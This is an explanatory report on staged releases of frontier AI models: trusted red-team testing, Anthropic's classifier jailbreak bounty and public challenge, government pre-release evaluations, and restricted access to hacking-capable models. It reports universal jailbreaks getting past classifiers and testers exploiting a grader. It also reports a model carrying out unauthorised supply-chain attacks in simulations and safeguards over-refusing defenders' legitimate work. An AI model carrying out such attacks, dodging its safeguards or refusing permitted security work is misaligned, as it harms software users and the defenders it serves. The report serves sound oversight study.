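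A closed beta is less useful for keeping a capability from the public when a competitor offers it to everyone, because people who want it can go elsewhere. Competition has much less effect on a closed beta's value for finding faults in the developer's own product. Claude was no less likely to obey a malicious email after Perplexity opened its browser to everyone, and Anthropic's customers were still better off if 1,000 people encountered that problem before a million did.

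## Trusted testers recruited to find faults

Trusted testers look for faults deliberately, whereas beta users mostly come across them while doing something else. Paying skilled people to attack a product also partly makes up for the lack of real attackers in small betas such as the Claude for Chrome pilot.

The developer is mostly trusting testers to handle what they learn responsibly. Testers often use a version of the model with weaker safeguards than the public will get, and they know about its faults before the developer has fixed them.

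### Who the testers are

| Testers | What they gain | What they are best at | Time they get | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired red teams | A fee, and perhaps another contract | Planned attacks in one field | Days to weeks | Whatever the contract allows |
| Outside safety researchers | Early results and a reputation | New tests, and risks the developer had not considered | Days to weeks | Often only after the developer's review |
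| Government institutes | Advance knowledge of security risks | Hacking, biological and chemical risks | Often about a week | Depends on the agreement and on the government |
| Bounty hunters | A prize if they succeed | Persistence and variety | A week to two months in Anthropic's 2025 tests | Limited by disclosure rules |

A hired team is paid whether or not it finds faults, and it may not want to annoy its client. Google DeepMind pays its outside testers but does not name them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison of eight developers. The testers choose their own methods, and DeepMind's staff then rate how serious the findings are and write the reports.

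A bounty hunter earns little without finding a successful attack, so they have a strong reason to keep trying. But once they can collect the full prize for a moderately good attack, they have no reason to spend another week on a better one.

### An invited bounty and a public challenge

Two tests that Anthropic ran around the start of 2025 come closest to an experiment on how many testers a developer needs. In both, classifiers screened users' requests and the model's answers for help with weapons. The testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards across a whole class of harmful requests.

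*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) first describes an invitation-only bounty, for which Anthropic chose 405 of 800 applicants based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. It counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The testers submitted 113 reports, but no tester got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

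Anthropic traced one report that at first seemed successful to a mistake in the surrounding software, which let the model keep writing briefly after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues also found that many of the best-scoring reports had exploited the grading system more than the safeguards, a predictable result of paying people by score.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company then let anyone attack a later version. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, and one of them, a team of two, found a universal jailbreak.

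| | Invited bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | 3–10 February 2025 |
| Who could enter | 405 invited people | Anyone |
| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Task | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry after seeing which answers had passed | Automatic grading of each attempt |
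| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

The numbers are too small to show that a large open crowd found what a selected group had missed. Suppose both systems were equally hard to break and a universal jailbreak took 3,700 hours of work on average. The chance of finding none in 4,720 hours would then be e^(−4,720/3,700), or about 28%. If the borderline case counts as a second success, the chance falls to about 8%.

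The systems also differed. The prototype in the invited bounty was so cautious that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. Anthropic then reworked the classifiers to refuse far fewer harmless requests, which may have made them easier to get past. The public challenge had fewer questions, all on one subject, and its automatic grader showed people at once whether an answer was good enough, which a real criminal would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live product it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them.

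The number of participants is uncertain too. Anthropic counted 339 people in the public challenge, which is also the number who passed the first question, so the count probably leaves out others who tried and gave up.

A clean result from a carefully chosen group did not mean that the next version would survive a week in public. A developer may learn more from when the successes came than from how many people took part. If Anthropic had ended the challenge after five days, it would have reported no successes. People apparently needed that time to learn how the system behaved, although the cash prizes Anthropic announced on the third day may also have made them try harder.

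Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 1,700 hours of red teaming and 198,000 attempts on a newer set of classifiers turned up one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. By the same calculation, testers would have a 63% chance of finding no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours even if the new system were no harder to break than the one in the public challenge. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so human testers' failure to find one may also be weak evidence that a system can withstand attackers who use software.

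### Researchers and government institutes

In December 2024 OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models, with a deadline of 10 January 2025. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* suggested that researchers build new evaluations or make controlled demonstrations of serious harm that widely used models could not yet cause. OpenAI called the programme "not a replacement" for its formal testing. That seems right, since researchers who choose their own projects are good at finding risks that nobody had thought of, but together they may leave large areas untested.

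Government institutes have a narrower focus. AISI had begun testing models before release by early 2024, and later that year it and its US counterpart published joint evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let both institutes test their models before release. A company can hire a good hacker, but it can't easily find out what a foreign intelligence service is able to do. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* explains that the institutes' testing needs national security expertise that only they and the agencies they work with have.

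AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra is a good argument for having outsiders test a model. In OpenAI's simulation of the Hugging Face attack, Astra never went after a forbidden target. AISI ran its own simulations and found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The scenarios differed, so both results can be correct, but OpenAI's result alone would have been too reassuring. AISI published its finding on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI released the model.

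The American institute, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to a page of the same name from NIST, the standards agency that houses it, CAISSI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on hacking, biological and chemical risks. A developer therefore learns little from a clean CAISSI result about other risks, such as whether a chatbot encourages emotional dependence.

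CAISI is also in a weak position. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) says it has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Its officials now report informally to a White House office, and critics worry that the administration could alter or mute its findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

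NIST still lists new guidance from CAISI, so ABC News slightly overstates the case when it reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research. But the 2026 model assessments on NIST's list are of Chinese models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. American developers may still learn a lot from CAISI in private, but the public currently gets very little evidence from it about American models.

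### How many days testers get

Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of published testing times that miclchen compiled with Claude's help and spot-checked, shows that testers usually get much less.

| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
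| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Access 7 days before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days |

The entries for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 match the Future of Life Institute's findings. The other entries rely on passages miclchen quotes from developers' system cards and METR's reports. For o3, OpenAI's system card gives 15 days and METR gives three weeks, which would be the same if OpenAI was counting working days.

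AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a Monday and Anthropic released it the following Monday, which left five working days. METR received its first version of GPT-5 much earlier, 20 working days before the release, though it may not have kept access the whole time. Many developers publish no times at all, so these times may not be typical. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Google DeepMind reported that its longest access was three to five weeks and xAI reported more than five, but neither named the testers.

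Short access limits the kinds of fault that testers can find. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that testers with three weeks or less can use existing tools to find obvious weaknesses, but usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it had too little time with the model to develop the experiments it needed. A less scrupulous tester could have run its standard tests and reported finding nothing serious.

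Developers reply that longer testing delays releases and takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues add that a model may change so much during 20 working days that the testers' version no longer resembles the one the public gets. A developer can address this by giving testers each new version as it appears. OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5 and then the final candidates.

The delay is also partly the developer's choice. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 finished after its staff were widely using the model. A developer could give outside testers more time, without delaying the public launch, by sharing a model with them at the same time as with its own employees. Testers could also continue after the release, when their findings could still lead a developer to withdraw a model it hosts.

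Extra days help much less if testers can't see enough of the model. Safeguards can hide its capabilities, and query limits can leave testers with too few results to draw conclusions from. Charnock and colleagues therefore want some testers to have versions that don't refuse requests, or to be able to train the model further and examine its internal workings.

### Confidentiality and the Sora protest

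Testers usually have to accept limits on what they publish. They need OpenAI's approval to publish anything based on pre-release access, and OpenAI decides what its system cards include about their work, according to the Future of Life Institute. Once the model is out, testers can publish without approval if they rerun their tests on the public version. Anthropic and xAI may review and redact reports. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said its testers could publish without approval after a release.

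Readers of an approved report can't tell what the developer removed. But testers handle working jailbreaks and sometimes details of dangerous pathogens, which would help attackers if published. That is a good reason to withhold an attack's method, but not the fact that it worked. A developer could let testers publish their conclusions in their own words, and could state how many passages it cut and why. METR obtained less than this from OpenAI, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

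Confidentiality terms also depend on testers' willingness to keep them. In 2024 OpenAI gave about 300 artists early access to Sora, its unreleased video generator. On 26 November some of them, in protest, put up a page on Hugging Face that let anyone use it. According to *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024), an account by one of the protesters, people made 217 videos in the three hours before OpenAI cut off access.

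In an open letter, the artists complained that they were doing unpaid testing for a company worth $150 billion, and that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. They thought the programme was mainly meant to advertise Sora. OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and free, and that nobody had to give feedback (Goldman, *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, 2024). It did require the artists to keep confidential details private (The Decoder, *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work*, 2024).

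OpenAI seems to have wanted the same people to find faults, give creative advice and produce attractive videos. Someone who joins to criticise a company's product will resent having to clear every video with that company. The number of testers also mattered. If each of 300 testers independently has a 1% chance of defying the company, the chance that at least one does is about 95%.

The protest did little damage because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and the artists never had the weights. OpenAI could end the leak in an afternoon, but it did this by pausing access for all the early testers, including those who had followed the rules. A leak of a working jailbreak would be harder to deal with, because people would still know the method after OpenAI paused access.

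### Who chooses the testers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that outside testing of the most advanced models is still at the developer's discretion. A developer can invite testers it expects to be lenient and not invite a harsh one back. Testers know this, so even an honest testing organisation may soften its wording to protect its access to the next model. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing before release for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

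Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without giving the UK's AISI early access, though similar American organisations had it. It was the first Anthropic model AISI had not tested before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic had not given a reason, but it may not have been entirely free to choose. The US government had asked developers not to share unreleased models with AISI and reportedly dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI received a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2.

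Developers have a legitimate reason to be selective about testers. A malicious tester could use a model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack, and a careless one could leak a company's secrets to a rival. Testers can also lose control of a model, as AISI did with Mythos 5 in July 2026.

Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries already manage similar risks. A developer can keep the model on its own servers, give testers temporary accounts with only the access they need, and log what they do. For the most sensitive work, it can bring them to its offices. These measures would not have prevented AISI's incident if the testing environment itself was faulty, but they weaken the case for excluding a competent institute altogether.

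The EU code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess a model's systemic risks, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the signatory can't find such evaluators after reasonable efforts. The developer still recruits the evaluators, so it may leave out critics. A public challenge like Anthropic's avoids this problem because anyone can enter. But a public challenge can only test finished safeguards, since no sensible developer would give the public a dangerous model with its safeguards switched off. For tests without safeguards, a developer could at least publish which organisations asked for access and which it turned down.

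## Restricted release to vetted organisations

Some capabilities are too dangerous to release to everyone, but withholding them entirely also does harm. In 2026 the main example was hacking. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a web browser helps the browser's maker repair it, but also helps criminals break into users' computers. Anthropic and OpenAI both decided to release their best hacking models first to organisations they had vetted.

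### Why defenders go first

If a developer releases such a model to everyone at once, attackers and defenders start searching the same software for flaws at the same time. An attacker needs only one flaw and an exploit (a program that uses the flaw to break in), while a defender has to confirm each flaw, write a repair, test it and get people to install it. Defenders would probably be slower at first, though in the long run they could use the model to check new software before releasing it. Giving defenders the model early lets them repair some of the worst flaws before attackers can find them.

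Suppose a model can find F serious flaws in important software, defenders repair r of them a week, and attackers get an equal model H weeks after the defenders. The number of flaws left when the attackers catch up is

F − r × H

If there are 1,000 flaws and 50 are repaired each week, 500 will remain after a ten-week head start. Doubling either the head start or the repair rate would clear them all.

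The plan therefore depends on three conditions. Vetting must keep attackers out, because an attacker who gets in early faces no delay. Defenders must repair what they find, or r stays low. Rivals must not soon release an equally capable model that attackers can use, since that would end the defenders' head start.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026. Its skill at writing software also made it very good at exploiting flaws in software. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the new model succeeded 181 times, according to company figures quoted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

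Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners: three large cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four hardware makers (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA), two security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It said it would not offer the model to the public, and that it first needed safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs of models like it.

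OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing". Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release creates publicity, but thought this caution was justified. He checked one of Anthropic's examples, a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and found that the code around the recent repair was that old.

### Outsiders on launch day

Despite the vetting, a small group of outsiders got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report described in The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). They got in through an Anthropic contractor's systems, apparently with some help from a person who worked for a contractor. They were still using the model when Bloomberg published its report two weeks later.

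The group said it was curious, and it reportedly did not use the model for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems. Its statement referred to "a report claiming unauthorised access", which suggests the company learned about the group from someone else.

David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, said a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). If 5,000 people had access and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be over 99%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model. That is a guess, but a developer should probably plan as if it were true.

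The group got in through a supplier, so choosing better partners would not have prevented this leak. A developer that vets its users also has to secure every system that gives access to the model.

The damage was limited because the model stayed on hosted systems and only a few people had gained unauthorised access. They could use the model during the head start meant for vetted organisations, but other attackers still had to wait for it to end. A leak of the weights would have done far more damage.

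### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

Defenders used the model heavily. The first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

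These companies own their code and employ people to repair it. Open-source software is harder to fix because volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, with these results by 22 May:

| Open-source flaws | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
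| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those reported, patched | 75 |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking. At the maintainers' request, Anthropic sent 175 of the 530 reported flaws without checking them, so the severity of those 175 is only the model's estimate.

Maintainers had patched 75 of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, or 14%. If the unchecked flaws are as likely to be serious as the checked ones, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched about 2% of them.

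Anthropic gives three reasons for the low number of patches. Under its disclosure policy, maintainers normally have 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and it expected many more patches within that time. It may also have missed some patches, because maintainers do not always announce them. But it accepts that the low number partly reflects a real problem, because its reports were adding to the work of already overworked maintainers.

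The first reason is sound, because only 45 days had passed since the launch and no flaw reported in that time had reached the deadline. The third is more worrying, because waiting won't solve it. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used open-source project curl, was already spending hours a day on AI-assisted security reports before Mythos Preview came out, and many of them were good.

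Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but the true figure is probably higher because that average presumably leaves out flaws that nobody has patched yet. Reporting was also slow. Six and a half weeks after launch, Anthropic had reported 530 of the 3,900 flaws. Reporting all of them at that rate would take about 11 months, and the actual rate was lower because Anthropic had reported some of the 530 before launch.

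A patch protects only people who install it, and attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The security bodies Cloud Security Alliance, SANS Institute and OWASP jointly warned that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers who exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them, CyberScoop reported.

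The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the figures "fishy". He objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details, so readers had to trust the company.

His objection is partly fair. Anthropic can't publish details of unpatched flaws without helping attackers. At launch it published cryptographic hashes of many reports. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, so when Anthropic releases a report, anyone can check that it hasn't changed since April. But outsiders can't use a hash to judge whether a flaw is serious. Anthropic could safely have told them more, such as how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws had been repaired.

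### How soon rivals caught up

Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. By then the UK's AISI had tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in late April. GPT-5.5 succeeded on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks 71.4% of the time, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

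GPT-5.5 was also the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete a simulated attack on a company's network, though the network had no active defences (The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). On 30 April, 23 days after the Mythos announcement, Willison (2026) pointed out that anyone could already use GPT-5.5.

Mythos Preview may still have been better at writing exploits, since Anthropic reports that it came first on two benchmarks of that skill. But AISI's evidence on finding flaws favours Schneier's view.

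This did not necessarily end the defenders' head start, because the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards to stop it writing exploits. Attackers had an equal model only if they could get past those safeguards. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without effective safeguards. Open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, are not far behind.

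The head start was therefore probably between a few weeks and a year. This was enough time for a company like Mozilla to fix hundreds of flaws, but 11 months of reports to volunteers would take up nearly all of the head start even if it lasted a year.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that it chose them because a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic, in most cases affecting more than 100 million people. Many were in industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's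 security requirements first.

Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such a model. Even if the number were only 200,000, the programme's 200 members would be about 0.1% of it. At that rate of expansion, most defenders would get the model long after attackers had an equally capable one.

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. A week earlier, it had written that no developer it knew of had strong enough safeguards for such a release, and that the difficulty was making them both strong and precise. It gave up some precision for Fable 5, so the model's safeguards also catch some harmless requests. Anthropic expected the safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions.

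Anthropic gave vetted organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. It repeated this arrangement with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports, and with version 5.2 in November.

Releasing a public version with safeguards lets most people use a new model for ordinary work without waiting for software defenders to finish. But vetting then no longer keeps the underlying model away from attackers, so protection depends on whether the safeguards work. An attacker who wanted Mythos Preview had to get into a partner's or a contractor's systems, whereas misusing the public version takes only an account and a jailbreak, so far more people can try.

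In August, Anthropic began letting business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 without giving them direct access to the model. The scans run through a product called Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a malicious user can steer the model directly. Someone who can only receive a patch cannot ask for an exploit. But customers still learn where the flaws are, so a scan of software that other people also use could help an attacker.

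### OpenAI's vetted programmes

OpenAI admitted more people from the start. According to TestingCatalog, in April 2026 it expanded Trusted Access for Cyber, its vetting programme for security work, from a small pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. They could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests.

By May OpenAI had three levels of access. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a request for an exploit for a flaw that was already public, which a defender might want to check that a repair works. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a tool to find out-of-date software. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the exploit and ran it against a live system. OpenAI offered it only as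 a preview for specialised work such as authorised test attacks, with stricter checks on users.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. Security researchers complained that it still refused too often. In August OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5.6-Cyber, based on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol, and divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders the general models with fewer safeguards, and Daybreak Red adds the specialised models.

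OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed advanced requests, such as getting past a login or combining several exploits:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Passing the vetting for Daybreak Blue made almost no difference to how these requests were handled. Blue removes the separate filters around the model, but GPT-5.6 Sol is also trained to refuse them, and it still did. The refusals matter a lot to someone whose job is to test a bank's defences by attacking them, though they matter little to someone who analyses malware.

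The safety of a model that completes 95% of such requests also depends heavily on good vetting. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards increase the risk of misuse by people and unwanted actions by the model. The company checks users' identities, monitors their work and makes them confirm in writing that the work is authorised. Since September it has also required individuals to log in with a hardware security key, which makes an account much harder to steal.

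### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

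OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. On a set of jailbreak attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also has other filters and monitoring behind the model's own refusals. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk get stricter refusals, so there is now a level of access below that of an ordinary customer.

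On 3 September OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak. Paying ChatGPT users and API developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Access to advanced hacking work was on a separate schedule, under which a small group of testers would get it first, followed by defenders in Daybreak Blue.

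The early release of GPT-6 Astra was more useful for revealing faults in the model and its safeguards, before millions of people used it, than for fixing vulnerabilities. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes the early access as a chance for businesses to address vulnerabilities, but it lasted only a few days, and a single serious flaw takes about two weeks to patch. Defenders' lasting advantage comes from being able to use Astra for tasks that the public version refuses.

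### Claude Mythos 5.2 and its verification programmes

By November 2026, Anthropic was granting restricted access by application rather than by invitation. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two programmes through which people can apply to use the model, one for security work and one for biology. The price of input had also fallen, from $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos 5.2.

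Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
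| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

An independent researcher can apply for Defense Access with a passport, a description of their work and a paid account. An organisation that wants Red Team Access must also show that it does this work professionally, for example with staff certifications or a report from an earlier test. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each application for Specialized Access. Anthropic prohibits some uses in every tier, including extortion and mass destruction of data.

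Anthropic relies on organisations to confirm that they have the required security measures, such as background checks on staff, so a careless applicant could exaggerate. Other rules do more to limit the damage from a leak. Organisations must replace the keys that give programs access to the model at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. Anthropic also keeps most users' requests and the model's answers to look for misuse.

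The programme covers Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos. On one hacking test, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6%, while Mythos 5.1, which came out only in September, scored 61.7%. A capability restricted to one special model soon appears in the standard ones, so a developer that wants to keep controlling it has to extend the vetting to those too.

### The defenders left outside

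Safeguards against attackers also get in the way of defenders. The leading models were refusing a large share of many defenders' requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could also interrupt work unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but for a company using the API, the task stops.

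The harm to defenders without access is hard to measure, because nobody records the flaws they would have found with a better model. Small organisations are also more likely to miss out. A large company has staff who can complete an application and wait for a decision, while a small hospital with one IT technician may not know that the programme exists.

Other critics object that restriction makes the AI companies too powerful and favours firms that are already large. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Three of the named partners, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, sell security products, and their competitors outside the programme had no access to the model. Restriction also let Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from a dangerous capability while both were considering going public.

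It makes sense to start with some large firms because their repairs also protect others. When Microsoft repairs Windows, it protects every small business that installs the update. But this reason does not apply when the benefit stays with the firm and its customers. At one partner bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, which protected that bank and its customer. A smaller bank outside the programme could have benefited from the same help.

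Both companies have since offered help to smaller defenders. In August Anthropic announced $35 million in free use of its models for open-source security. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which the company aims to provide over six months, starting in the United States. Water and electricity companies, local governments and community banks get priority. By the time of that announcement, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak.

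These subsidies should help with the price, though part of what they provide is use of the companies' own products, which costs the companies less than the stated value. A small water company will still need someone to act on the results, so OpenAI's offer of training and hands-on support may be worth more to it than free access.

Smaller organisations can also get help from security firms. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists partners such as Accenture, IBM, KPMG, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which use the models on behalf of their customers. The models stay with the partner, so fewer people can misuse them. But this makes small organisations more dependent on large firms, which critics already thought restricted release favoured.

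Anthropic suggested when it launched Project Glasswing that an independent body might eventually take over large projects of this kind. In its current programme, Anthropic still makes most of the decisions and can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules. Rejected applicants can reapply to Anthropic after seven days.

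## Launching in one country or region first

A developer can select its first users by where they live instead of checking who they are. This takes much less work than vetting, though it lets in any attacker who lives in the region. A regional launch mainly gives the developer a smaller audience that shares a language or two and lives under one set of laws.

Some companies launch in one region to test a system at limited scale. Others start where they can work in the local language and have enough support staff, which is probably why OpenAI's 2026 programme of hands-on help for water companies and community banks starts in the United States. A company may also wait to launch in a region until it has satisfied the regulators there, or launch first where the laws are less strict.

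Only a launch meant as a test reliably produces evidence of safety. Starting in English because the filters work best in English prevents some failures, but it doesn't show the developer how the system behaves in Hindi. A legal delay may lead to better privacy controls, but nobody learns from it how the system works for people who can't use it yet. Companies often don't explain their choice of country, so the best clues to their reasons are what they measured in the first region and what they changed before launching in the next.

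### Soft launches and BlenderBot 3

Makers of mobile games and apps call a quiet regional release a soft launch. They typically pick a small country that resembles their main market, such as Canada for the United States. They measure how many people come back the next day, how much they spend and how often the app crashes, then improve the product or cancel it. These measurements are good at revealing crashes and boredom but poor at revealing a rare harmful answer, since a user who gets one may still come back the next day.

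Meta ran something like a soft launch for BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot, on a website open only to adults in the United States. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) report in *BlenderBot 3* that the company bought a few adverts to attract the first users and recorded their reactions to 9,197 messages from the largest version. Users liked 4% of the messages. They flagged 1.15% as off topic, 1.1% as incorrect or nonsensical, and 0.16% (about 15 messages) as rude or inappropriate.

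Meta announced the chatbot BlenderBot 3 on 5 August 2022. Meta AI's launch post, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), explains that researchers cannot predict or simulate every conversation, so they needed to see how the public would use the bot. The post gives no reason for choosing the United States, but Meta had trained the bot only on English, and the terms of use let Meta publish the conversations for research.

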